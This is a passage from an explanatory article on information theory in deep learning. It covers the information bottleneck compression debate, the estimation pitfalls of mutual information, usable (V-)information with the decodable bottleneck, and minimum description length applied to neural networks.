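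They compared layers on the information plane, whose axes are I(X;T) and I(T;Y). Each layer is a point on or below the information curve. The path they drew for a typical network was hypothetical, since they had not measured one. They argued from finite-sample error bounds that compression is necessary for generalization, but saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the best point on the curve.

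### The 2017 experiment

Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked real networks in the plane. Their inputs were the 4,096 strings of twelve binary digits, with each digit standing for one of twelve evenly spread points on a sphere. The label depended only on features that stay the same when the sphere rotates, so the inputs fall into 64 groups, and all inputs within a group have the same label probability. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used handwritten digits only to check the statistics of the gradients, though later papers sometimes describe the experiment as one on handwritten digits.

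The networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each hidden unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small random batch of examples. To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and took the list of bin numbers across a layer as T, so they could count how often each list occurred over all 4,096 inputs. They did this for 50 networks with different random starting weights and training samples.

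The networks followed similar paths. In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), I(T;Y) rose quickly as the networks fitted the labels. Over the following thousands of epochs, I(X;T) slowly fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the compression phase and suggested that it largely explains why deep networks avoid overfitting.

The effect of compression on I(T;Y), the information a layer carries about the labels, depended on the size of the training sample. When the network trained on 85% of the inputs, I(T;Y) mostly kept rising during compression, but when it trained on 5%, I(T;Y) fell substantially. They calculated I(T;Y) from the true rule rather than from the training labels, so this fall means worse predictions on new inputs. They attributed the fall largely to compression, which makes their results harder to reconcile with the suggestion that compression prevents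 overfitting.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to noise in the gradients. At first, the average gradient was much larger than its variation from batch to batch, so the weights moved steadily in one direction. Around epoch 350 this reversed, and the weights began to drift almost at random among settings with a low training error. They argued that this drift maximizes H(X|T) and so minimizes I(X;T).

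They used the same mechanism to explain why depth helps. A network with one hidden layer had not captured the label information well after 10,000 epochs, while one with six hidden layers had captured all of it at the output within 400. In their account, the time random drift takes to remove information grows exponentially with the number of bits removed. If removing k bits took 2ᵏ units of time, removing six at once would take 64 units, but three layers that removed two bits each would take 12 in total.

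Finally, they claimed that the trained layers lie on or very close to the information curve. For each layer, they put its forecasts p(y|t) into the formula for the best encoder and searched for the β that brought this encoder closest to the layer's actual encoder. The fit was good for all five layers they plotted, and β fell with depth, as the 2015 proposal had suggested.

### Replacing the activation function

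Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* and found the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with the more common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. ReLU's output has no upper limit, so they used 100 equal bins between the smallest and largest activations during training. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still generalized well.

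They saw the same contrast in a larger network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although they did only one run for each activation function. Other activation functions also fitted the pattern. Softsign, which levels off at both ends but more gently than tanh, gave modest compression, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, gave none.

One neuron is enough to show why. Suppose that X has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the neuron outputs tanh(wX), and T is the bin that the output falls into. X determines the bin, so I(X;T) is simply the entropy of T. For 30 equal bins, the values are:

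| Weight w | Share of inputs in the two outermost bins | Binned I(X;T), bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 4.63 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 |
| 2 | 40% | 4.16 |
| 5 | 74% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.15 |

With a small weight, all outputs are close to zero and occupy only a few bins. At a weight of 1, they spread almost evenly, and the information is close to its maximum of log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits. With larger weights, the neuron saturates and most outputs are close to −1 or 1. T then gives little more than the sign of X, so the information falls towards 1 bit. With a ReLU neuron, half of the inputs always give zero, but the other half have their outputs spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the information eventually rises by about half a bit each time the weight doubles.

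A tanh network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones will therefore show a rise and then a fall. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the weights in their networks grew considerably during training. Saturation also shrinks the gradients, which can explain why the second phase is so slow.

### Why the exact value never falls

In the medical example, suppose a tanh neuron receives −3, −1, 1 and 3 for the four test readings. With a weight of 1, its outputs are −0.995, −0.762, 0.762 and 0.995, which fall into four different bins and carry 2 bits. With a weight of 2, the outputs for the two high readings are 0.964 and 0.99999, which share a bin, as do those for the two low readings. The binned T is now the coarse code {1,2} and {3,4}, which carries 1 bit about the reading. But the network's next layer receives the unbinned outputs, which still differ for all four readings and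 so carry 2 bits at both weights.

The same holds for whole layers. In a network without internal noise, the input determines T. If there are finitely many inputs and the activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is, almost any choice of weights gives each input its own activations. I(X;T) then equals H(X), so for the 2017 data it stays at 12 bits throughout training. If the input is continuous, I(X;T) is generally infinite, because an activation with unlimited decimal places can specify the input to any precision. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the changes in the earlier plots must have been estimation errors rather than changes in mutual information. ReLU can lose some information, because inputs that set every unit in a layer to zero become indistinguishable.

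Saxe and colleagues confirmed that the measured compression depends heavily on the bins. When they used bins as fine as the computer's own number format, most layers kept 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. When they made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, where tanh flattens out, most layers of the tanh network no longer compressed. The 2019 journal version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* says in its abstract that the original claims reflect assumptions made to obtain a finite value for mutual information.

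Another common way to get a finite value is to add noise to the activations for the measurement only, but this has the same weakness. Suppose a linear neuron with weight 3 feeds a second one with weight 1. If the input and the noise added to the first neuron's output both have variance 1, the measurement at that neuron is ½ log₂(1 + 9) = 1.66 bits. Changing the weights to 1 and 3 leaves the pair's output the same for every input, but lowers the measurement to 0.5 bits.

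Estimates can even violate the data processing inequality. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, describes a network with a 2-unit layer followed by a 12-unit layer. Throughout training, the later layer appeared to hold more information about the input, because 12 units have many more combinations of bins. Estimates of I(T;Y) can also be badly wrong. One study that Geiger reviews estimated I(T;Y) at about 1 bit for the last layer of a network that classified 96.9% of handwritten digits correctly. With ten equally common digits, that accuracy requires at least 3 bits.

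### Gradient noise and overfitting

Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposal that randomness in the gradient causes compression. They trained networks with the gradient computed over the full training set, which removes the randomness between batches. The tanh networks compressed about as much as they did when trained on random batches. The change from steady to noisy gradients also occurred in ReLU and linear networks that never compressed.

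They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random drift creates uncertainty about which weights a training run will end with. But I(X;T) concerns a single network with fixed weights, where the uncertainty is about which input produced a given activation. A wide spread of possible weights doesn't imply that any one of the resulting networks discards information about its input.

To test whether compression is linked to generalization, they used linear networks, whose information they could calculate exactly after assuming a noise level. One network generalized well and another overfitted badly, but I(X;T) didn't fall in either. A tanh network trained on 30% of the 2017 data did compress, but it also overfitted.

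Another experiment supports part of the original intuition. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the target. The network's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs first grew and then shrank, while its information about the relevant ones increased. It learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs while fitting the labels rather than afterwards. The total I(X;T) kept rising, so this compression would not have shown up in the standard information plane.

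### The reply and the adaptive estimators

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded on OpenReview, where researchers publicly discuss submitted papers, under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators and still found no such phases in ReLU networks. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck* (2022). Noshad and colleagues later tested the disputed example with their own estimator and did find the phases. Shwartz-Ziv's later account, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), cites this result among the evidence for the original claims.

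Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, identified a problem with the bins that Saxe and colleagues had used for ReLU. The largest activation can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and between epochs. If a single range covers them all, the activations of a layer with small values can all fall in the lowest bin, and the layer then appears to hold no information. Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for each layer and epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. They got very similar results with an estimator that adds noise in proportion to a layer's largest activation.

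They trained 50 networks for each activation function on the 2017 task. The ReLU networks behaved very differently from one another, although only their random starting weights varied. Some compressed first and then fitted, some only fitted, and in others the hidden layers barely moved on the information plane. Averaging mostly cancelled out these differences. On average, tanh networks compressed the most, but networks using three functions without an upper limit (ELU, Swish and centred softplus) also compressed.

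Chelombiev and colleagues found that compression in ReLU networks became strong when they added L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. The compression came late in training, while test accuracy was still improving. Networks without the penalty usually overfit at that stage. However, across individual networks, accuracy did not correlate significantly with compression in the hidden layers. Only compression in the output layer was associated with better generalization.

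These results show that compression doesn't require saturation, but they don't establish that information is lost, because the adaptive bins are still not part of the network itself. Geiger also considers these bins particularly hard to interpret, since they change from one epoch to the next and are narrowest where the activations are densest.

### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X;T) meaningful by adding a little random noise to the output of every hidden unit, both in training and in use. The next layer received the noisy value, so the network itself lost small differences between activations. Moderate noise had little effect on accuracy. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a network made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

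Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single noisy tanh neuron to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs coincide. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and once all four are distinguishable, they carry 2 bits of information about the input. The neuron then saturates for the three inputs of the same class, one after another. The information falls to 1.5 bits when two of their outputs merge, and to 0.81 bits when the third joins them. With more noise, these three outputs are never distinguishable, so the information rises as the two classes separate and does not fall afterwards.

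The full 2017 network behaved the same way when Goldfeld and colleagues added noise. In its fifth layer, I(X;T) rose while the activations of different inputs spread out, then fell once the activations gathered into tight clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label. The binned estimate followed a similar course. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies had been measuring clustering. Binning is a reasonable way to measure it, because tightly clustered activations occupy few bins even if the network could still distinguish them.

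Clustering can occur without saturation. A purely linear version of the noisy network also compressed, because it projected the inputs onto fewer dimensions and formed clusters there. Networks can also generalize well without clustering. When Goldfeld and colleagues used a penalty that keeps each layer's weight vectors roughly perpendicular and of equal length, the clusters and the compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. The network trained without the penalty compressed in its fourth and fifth layers while its test loss was getting worse.

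Clustering can also occur when the information plane shows no compression. In a convolutional network for handwritten digits, the binned information stayed near log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits in every layer, even with only two bins per unit, because nearly every one of the 10,000 images had its own pattern of bins. Yet in the last two layers, images of the same digit had clearly moved closer together than images of different digits.

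### Networks that round their own activations

Lorenzen and colleagues measured information exactly, without adding noise, by training networks that round each activation to one of 256 values before passing it on. This rounding resembles binning, except that the next layer receives only the rounded value, so the network also loses whatever the rounding removes. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on the 2017 task.

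| Layers, averaged over 50 runs | tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Fits, then compresses | Fits, then compresses |
| Last hidden layer | Fits and compresses, with a brief early compression | Fits, no compression |
| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant, near the maximum | Fit, little or no compression |

The compression phase was therefore not purely an artefact of binning, but in the hidden layers it was much more limited than it appeared in the 2017 plots. The ReLU results agree with those of Saxe and colleagues.

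ReLU layers did compress slightly in one case. Lorenzen and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units, and I(X;T) dipped in these layers around epoch 1,500. This narrow network reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but their hidden layers kept nearly all the information about the input throughout training, even with rounding. Networks that do the task well may therefore show no measurable compression.

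Geiger reviews two other studies in which the units took only two values, with different results. In one, the weights were also limited to two values, and all layers fitted and compressed at the same time. In the other, the units were random, and I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both rose throughout training.

### A new horizontal axis

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, which they revised in 2026, propose to measure something else. Their starting point is synergy, the information that several inputs give only in combination. If Y is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1, neither bit alone is informative about Y, but the two together determine it. They replace I(X;T) with

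(1/2N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)]

where Xᵢ is one of the N input features, X₋ᵢ is all the others, and Q combines the network's prediction with the label in a way that emphasizes correct predictions. The measure is low when the prediction depends on all the features together. The vertical axis becomes the information that the prediction carries about the label.

With these axes, Westphal and colleagues found compression for tanh, ReLU and three other activation functions, whereas the standard plane showed it only for tanh. They also found it in image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers. They still estimated the information with bins, but repeated the results with a second method.

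The new measure uses only the inputs, predictions and labels, so a fall in it is not evidence for the original claim that the hidden layers discard information about the input. It is also an odd measure of complexity, because it is lower for random labels than for labels that copy one digit. Suppose a network perfectly predicts the labels of the twelve-digit strings from the previous section, so that Q is the label. If the label copies the first digit, the measure is 0.5 bits. If the labels are random, it is about 0.25 bits, since knowing eleven digits determines the label about half of the time. If the label records whether the number of 1s is odd, the measure is zero.

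### Which claims survive?

Geiger's review covers 20 sets of experiments. Six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Many of these results don't contradict one another, because different estimators measure different things even when the plots have the same axis labels. Most of the estimators are sensitive to the geometry of the activations, and give lower values when activations cluster or shrink towards a point. Geiger still considers the information plane useful as a summary of that geometry.

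The fitting phase is well supported. Most studies find that I(T;Y), the mutual information between a layer and the label, rises during training, and an accurate classifier must carry information about the label through every layer. But training directly rewards this increase, so it is weak evidence for the bottleneck.

Only some deep networks fit first and compress later. Compression is most consistent in the output layer, where a network produces fewer distinct outputs as its predictions become more confident. In hidden layers, it depends on the activation function, initial weights, regularization and layer width. It also occurs with full-batch training, so it doesn't require gradient noise. Compression in the hidden layers is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization, though the two could still be correlated.

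The claim that trained layers lie close to the information curve depends entirely on binning the activations. In the 2017 task, the 64 groups of equivalent inputs are a sufficient statistic, so 6 bits about the input are enough to keep all the information about the label. Without binning, a tanh layer's activations hold 12 bits about the input, so every hidden layer would be at least 6 bits to the right of the point where the curve reaches its maximum.

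## Why can mutual information fail to single out a good representation?

Even if every mutual information were finite and known exactly, the information bottleneck would still have two problems. First, when the input determines the label, the bottleneck objective cannot select most of the codes on the information curve. Second, for any task, mutual information does not depend on how hard it is to extract information from a representation.

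### When the input determines the label

In the medical example, patients with the same reading can have different outcomes, but in most classification data each input has one correct label. Even if experts would disagree about a photograph, a training set usually contains it only once, so within the data the label is a function of the input. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) derived three consequences of this for the bottleneck in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*.

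In a variant of the medical example, patients with readings 1 and 2 are always ill and those with readings 3 and 4 never are. Suppose a code T reveals the label Y with probability a and is otherwise blank. When T is blank, both labels remain equally likely, so H(Y|T) = 1 − a bits and I(T;Y) = a bits. The code depends on X only through the label, so I(X;T) is also a bits. No code can hold more information about Y than about X, so this code is optimal for its size. As a goes from 0 to 1, these codes cover the whole rising part of the information curve.

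The bottleneck objective gives them the score

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) = (1 − β) a

The lowest score is at a = 0, where the code carries no information, if β is below 1, and at a = 1, where the code is the label, if β is above 1. At β = 1 all the codes tie. The first result is therefore that varying β does not trace the curve. The slope at the solution for a given β is 1/β, but this curve has a slope of 1 up to the corner and 0 after it. In the original medical example, every outcome is possible for every reading, which is enough to make the curve bend continuously.

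Armstrong explains the result by merging all inputs that have the same forecast. This leaves only the label itself to compress, so the curve is a diagonal line up to the label's entropy. More generally, according to Domb, the curve follows the diagonal exactly when Y determines the minimal sufficient statistic. Y can therefore contain some randomness, as long as inputs with different forecasts never lead to the same outcome.

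Kolchinsky and colleagues confirmed the problem on handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy two-unit bottleneck. Over the full range of β, they found only three kinds of solution. One kept about 11.5 bits about the image, another kept only the 3.3 bits needed for the digit, and the third kept nothing. The switch between the last two came at a β of about 2.2 instead of the predicted 1, probably because the training and the estimates were imperfect. *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach* (2025) reports that solutions from a newer method also cluster near the corner. This is an advantage for someone who wants only the corner, since in theory any β above 1 leads there.

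### Trivial codes along the whole curve

The code that randomly hides the label is hardly a useful summary of the input. To produce it, the encoder must already know the label. The second result is that such a code exists at every point on the rising part of the curve, so being on the curve does not make a representation interesting. (In Kolchinsky and colleagues' version, the encoder sends a fixed label instead of a blank.)

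Suppose that a data set has four equally common classes: border collies, golden retrievers, teapots and coffeepots. One might hope that the best one-bit code would separate the dogs from the pots. That code is optimal, but so are these others:

| Code | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and pots | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| {border collie, teapot} and {golden retriever, coffeepot} | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
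| The exact class half of the time, otherwise blank | 1 bit | 1 bit | 62.5% |

A variant called the deterministic information bottleneck penalizes H(T) instead of I(X;T). This rules out the third code, whose entropy is 2 bits, but the first two still tie. Choosing between them requires a measure of how similar the classes are. Tishby and colleagues had introduced the target Y to avoid choosing a distortion measure, but choosing a measure of class similarity is a similar decision.

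### Layers that all predict equally well

The third result is that successive layers do not trade prediction for compression in a network that classifies every example correctly. The last layer of such a network determines the label, so I(T;Y) = H(Y) there. By the data processing inequality, no earlier layer can hold less information about Y. All the layers therefore lie on the flat part of the curve and can differ only in I(X;T), which may be lower in later layers.

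If a network makes a few errors, only a small trade-off is possible. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty about Y can remain at a given error rate. For ten equally common digits and a 1% error rate, the limit is 0.11 bits, so the layers can differ by at most this much in I(T;Y), which has a maximum of 3.32 bits. The strict version of this result does not apply to the 2017 experiment because its labels were slightly random.

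### Objectives that reach the rest of the curve

To solve the first problem, Kolchinsky and colleagues squared the compression term:

minimize I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y)

In the yes-or-no example, the score is now a² − βa, which is lowest at a = β/2. A β of 1 gives half a bit, and any β of 2 or more gives the full label. Each extra bit about the input adds more to the a² term than the one before, so every point on the rising part of the curve has its own β. On handwritten digits, the network formed 10 clusters at β = 20, 6 at β = 5, 3 at β = 2 and 1 at β = 0.5.

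Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, proved that the square is one choice among many. Any function u that increases and is strictly convex, meaning that it gets steadily steeper, also works:

minimize u(I(X;T)) − β I(T;Y)

If the input determines the label, the rising part of the curve has slope 1, so the value of β that gives r bits is u′(r), the slope of u at r. This lets one choose the amount of compression in advance instead of training a network for each of many values of β. When the shape of the curve is unknown, one suggested choice is a steep exponential, u = exp(η(I(X;T) − r\*)). With a large η, the penalty is negligible below the target r\* and enormous above it, almost like a hard limit. With η = 200, networks reached targets of about 2 bits on handwritten digits and 16 bits on a set of questions sorted by type, and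 the exact value of β hardly mattered.

Another approach is to change the labels through label smoothing, a common training technique. Instead of assigning 100% probability to the correct class, a smoothed label might assign it 90% and spread the rest over the other classes. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model with a one-dimensional representation and a fixed classifier, varying the amount of smoothing also traces the curve.

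None of these methods removes the trivial codes. The squared objective can select a code of half a bit, but it gives the same score to every code at that point on the curve. In the three-cluster solution for handwritten digits, one cluster held only 1s, another only 7s, and the third all the other digits. Other training runs with the same β grouped the digits differently.

### Labels with a little noise

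Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that all three problems persist approximately when the labels are slightly noisy. If the joint distribution of X and Y is within ε of one in which X determines Y, measured by the sum of the absolute differences in probability, each result holds up to an error of order −ε log ε. For a fixed β above 1, the solution lies within about that distance of the corner. The trivial codes fall short of the best possible prediction by at most that order, and the layers of a network that follows the noiseless rule can trade at most that much prediction for compression.

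These worst-case limits can be loose. For a fair yes-or-no label with 1% of its values flipped at random, the exact formula for the coin-toss case shows that the encoder starts to keep information at β = 1.04, and keeps 0.9 bits at β = 1.17 and 0.998 bits at β = 2. In principle, varying β can reach every point on the rising part of the curve, but most of that part corresponds to a very narrow range of β. With labels as noisy as those in the original medical example, β works as intended.

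### Scrambling a representation

The second fault also applies to noisy labels. Suppose that a clinic renames its four test readings, so that symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for readings 2, 4, 1 and 3. The new code still carries 2 bits about the reading and 0.325 bits about the illness, because mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby listed this as one of two properties that make it important for deep networks. The transformation is harmless for a short table of symbols, but an encrypted message also has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text, although a reader without the key can learn almost nothing from it.

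Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues demonstrated the effect with neural networks in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019). They studied methods that learn without labels by maximizing an estimate of the mutual information between the representations of two parts of an image, in this case the top and bottom halves of a handwritten digit. Their encoders were invertible for any choice of weights, so the true mutual information could not change during training. They then tested each representation of the top half with a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features. Such a classifier was right about 85% of the time on the raw pixels.

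Training raised the accuracy above this level, even though the mutual information stayed constant. When Tschannen and colleagues instead trained the same kind of encoder to make the linear classifier fail, accuracy fell well below that for raw pixels. They also point out that a losslessly compressed image file keeps all the information in the image, yet a linear classifier would probably do badly on its raw bits. The benefit of these methods must therefore come partly from something other than mutual information, such as the network design or how the estimator works.

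### Simple and robust decisions

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, list four properties of a good representation for classification. The representation should be informative about the label, contain little other information, allow a simple decision rule, and change little when noise or a small distortion affects the input. The bottleneck objective measures only the first two properties.

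In one example, the information bottleneck objective has the same value for two neurons, although one is less robust to noise. Each input has two coordinates. In one class, the first coordinate ranges from 0 to ½ and the second is almost zero. In the other, the first is almost zero and the second ranges from ½ to 1. A neuron that outputs the second coordinate leaves a gap of nearly ½ between the classes. A neuron that outputs the sum leaves almost no gap, so a little noise can push an input across the boundary.

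Two networks can produce the same representation T for every input that can occur, even if the output of one changes abruptly just outside that range. No measurement of T on the original data can distinguish these networks, however information is defined. Detecting the difference requires adding noise to the inputs or examining the encoder itself.

Amjad and Geiger consider several remedies, one of which is to apply a fixed decision rule to the output, such as "class 1 if above ½", and measure the information in the decision. In one of their examples, two outputs carry equal information about a yes-or-no label, but the decision carries 1 bit for one output and none for the other. Measuring the decision rewards simplicity but not robustness. Adding noise to the representation can reward both, since classes that are far apart can still be told apart despite the noise. They conclude that networks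 trained with approximations to the bottleneck succeed at least partly because of such changes, and that it may be better to design penalties for the desired properties directly.

### Counting only what a decoder can extract

Instead of one fixed decision rule, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, allow a whole class of decoders, V. For example, V could contain all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain design. Each decoder f turns a representation t into a forecast f[t] of Y. The uncertainty that remains is the log loss of the best decoder in the class:

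H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[T](Y)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the decoder sees nothing. Predictive V-information is the difference:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

The class V must let a decoder ignore T, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

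Suppose that someone reading the medical test can only compare the symbol with one cut-off and give one forecast below it and another above it. The best choice of cut-off gives these values:

| Representation | Mutual information with Y | V-information, one cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Readings in order | 0.325 | 0.278 |
| Readings under the scrambled names | 0.325 | 0.039 |
| Coarse code {1,2} and {3,4} | 0.278 | 0.278 |

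Restoring the original names raises the V-information from 0.039 to 0.278 bits. Processing can therefore create usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. People ordinarily use deep networks for this reason, to turn pixels into features that a simple classifier can use. V-information can also depend on direction. If Y is a function of X that is easy to compute but hard to invert, X may be much more useful for predicting Y than Y is for predicting X.

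V-information is easier to estimate because it requires only training a decoder and measuring its loss. Xu and colleagues proved that, for bounded losses, the estimation error depends on the complexity of the class V and typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. In probing terms, V-information is the reduction in log loss that the best probe in V achieves with unlimited labels. Unlike a prequential code length, it does not reflect how many labels the probe needs to achieve that reduction.

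Xu and colleagues tried to recover the order of the frames in videos of two moving digits. When the motion followed a fixed rule, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it could not be used to recover the order. V-information, with a neural network as the decoder, was higher for frames that were closer together, and it recovered the order for frames less than nine steps apart. When the motion was partly random, V-information recovered the order of all 20 frames. The researchers also reconstructed networks of dependencies among simulated variables. V-information gave fewer wrong links than neural estimates of mutual information, even when the decoders assumed the wrong kind of distribution.

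*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) extends the measure to compare representations, by measuring how much information a decoder can extract from one but not from another. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single examples, which compares the probability of the actual outcome with and without the input. For an ill patient with reading 1, this is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. For a healthy patient with the same reading, it is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits, which is negative because the reading makes the decoder assign a lower probability to the actual outcome.

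### A bottleneck for a chosen class of decoders

*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) replaces mutual information with V-information in both terms of the bottleneck. It describes a game in which Bob trains an encoder and Alice then picks one of the classifiers in V that best fit her training data. Bob wants whichever one she picks to do well on new data.

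A representation T is V-sufficient if it maximizes I_V(T→Y), so that some classifier in V can do as well as possible. It is also V-minimal if, among such representations, it gives decoders in V the least ability to distinguish inputs with the same label. To measure that ability, Dubois and colleagues assign arbitrary labels to the inputs within each class and average the V-information T has about these labels over all possible labellings. In the version of the medical example where the reading determines the illness, ill patients have readings 1 and 2. There are four ways to label these two readings with 0 or 1. Two are constant, and a single cut-off can recover the other two, so the full reading scores 0.5 bits. The coarse code scores zero.

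With M_V(T) for this average, the objective is

minimize M_V(T) − β I_V(T→Y)

In practice, Bob attaches several classifiers of the type Alice uses to the encoder. He trains one to predict the real labels and the others to predict arbitrary labels assigned within each class. He trains the encoder to help the first classifier and hinder the others.

Dubois and colleagues proved that if the input determines the label and T is exactly V-sufficient and V-minimal, every classifier in V that fits the training data as well as possible also achieves the best possible loss on new data. Overfitting is impossible because no classifier in V can distinguish training examples from new ones with the same label. The proof requires these properties to hold for the true distribution, but Bob has only a sample from it.

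To test this on small photographs of ten kinds of object, they searched among classifiers that fitted the training data for the one that did worst on new images. They also recorded the average over ordinary classifiers. The table gives the log loss on new images, where lower is better.

| How Bob trains the encoder | Worst classifier | Average classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 10.23 | 4.62 |
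| Dropout, which switches off random units | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Variational approximation to the bottleneck | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable bottleneck, same class as Alice's | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Decodable bottleneck, smaller class | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Decodable bottleneck, larger class | 1.94 | 1.74 |

This setting was close to the theory and left out other common techniques for improving generalization. In standard classification, the method did slightly worse than dropout. In another experiment, Dubois and colleagues measured M_V in 562 convolutional networks that had fitted their training data. Its rank correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the best of four earlier measures on the same networks.

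### Choosing the class

V-information requires the user to choose V, and the ranking of representations can depend on that choice. A reader with one cut-off gets 0.278 bits from the coarse medical code and 0.039 from the scrambled readings. The ranking reverses for a reader with a full lookup table, who gets 0.325 bits from the scrambled readings and still 0.278 from the code.

The choice of decoder family V also affects trained networks. Dubois and colleagues trained encoders for one family and tested them with the same family or a different one. Results were best when the families matched and worst when the encoder had been trained for a more powerful decoder than the one used in testing, which could not separate the classes in the representation. Ordinary mutual information is the extreme case because it places no limits on the decoder. A larger V also makes the estimates less reliable.

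For a hidden layer, a natural choice of V is the part of the network that follows it. Choosing V is much harder when the aim is to hide information, because the user does not know what decoder someone else will try. Xu and colleagues examined representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one class of neural networks. On three standard data sets, the representations hid the attribute fairly well from that class, but networks of other designs could usually extract more information about it.

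## Do deep networks behave as minimum description length predicts?

Deep networks look like a counterexample to MDL. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a plain list of their labels takes 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or 166 kilobits. Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a network with a million weights takes about 200 times as many bits at the usual 32 bits per weight. The ½ log₂ n rule gives 7.8 million bits, which is still 47 times the length of the list. On either count, the network is a worse model than the list under MDL, yet such networks classify new photographs well.

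However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how many bits they need. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have only one parameter, α. There are arbitrarily large sets of points where, for any yes-or-no labelling, some value of α makes the sign of the curve match it. A set of 1,000 such points has 2^1,000 possible labellings, so for most of them α takes about 1,000 bits to specify. A million weights can take few bits if most of them need little precision.

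The ½ log₂ n rule also assumes that different parameter values give different predictions. In a network that computes w₁w₂x, only the product of the two weights matters, so together they take about ½ log₂ n bits to encode instead of log₂ n. Models with this kind of redundancy are called singular. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends MDL to singular models with a two-part code. The code's extra length depends on the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that can be far below half the number of weights.

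### Noisy weights

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), found a way to send imprecise weights cheaply. The receiver has the inputs, and the sender transmits the weights and then the network's errors. Instead of a single value, each weight has a normal distribution q, and the sender transmits a random draw from it. By the bits-back argument, this costs only D(q‖π) bits, where π is a distribution that both sides agreed on earlier. The total is

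D(q‖π), summed over the weights, + the average number of bits for the errors

Suppose π has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight with mean 0.5 takes 6.1 bits to describe if its standard deviation is 0.01, 2.8 bits if it is 0.1, and 0.6 bits if it is 0.5. A weight with the same distribution as π takes no bits. More noise reduces the bits needed for the weights but makes the errors larger, and training adjusts the means and noise levels to minimize the total bits for weights and errors. In a simpler version with fixed precision, the number of bits for the weights is proportional to the sum of their squares, so the common L2 penalty on large weights is a crude form of MDL.

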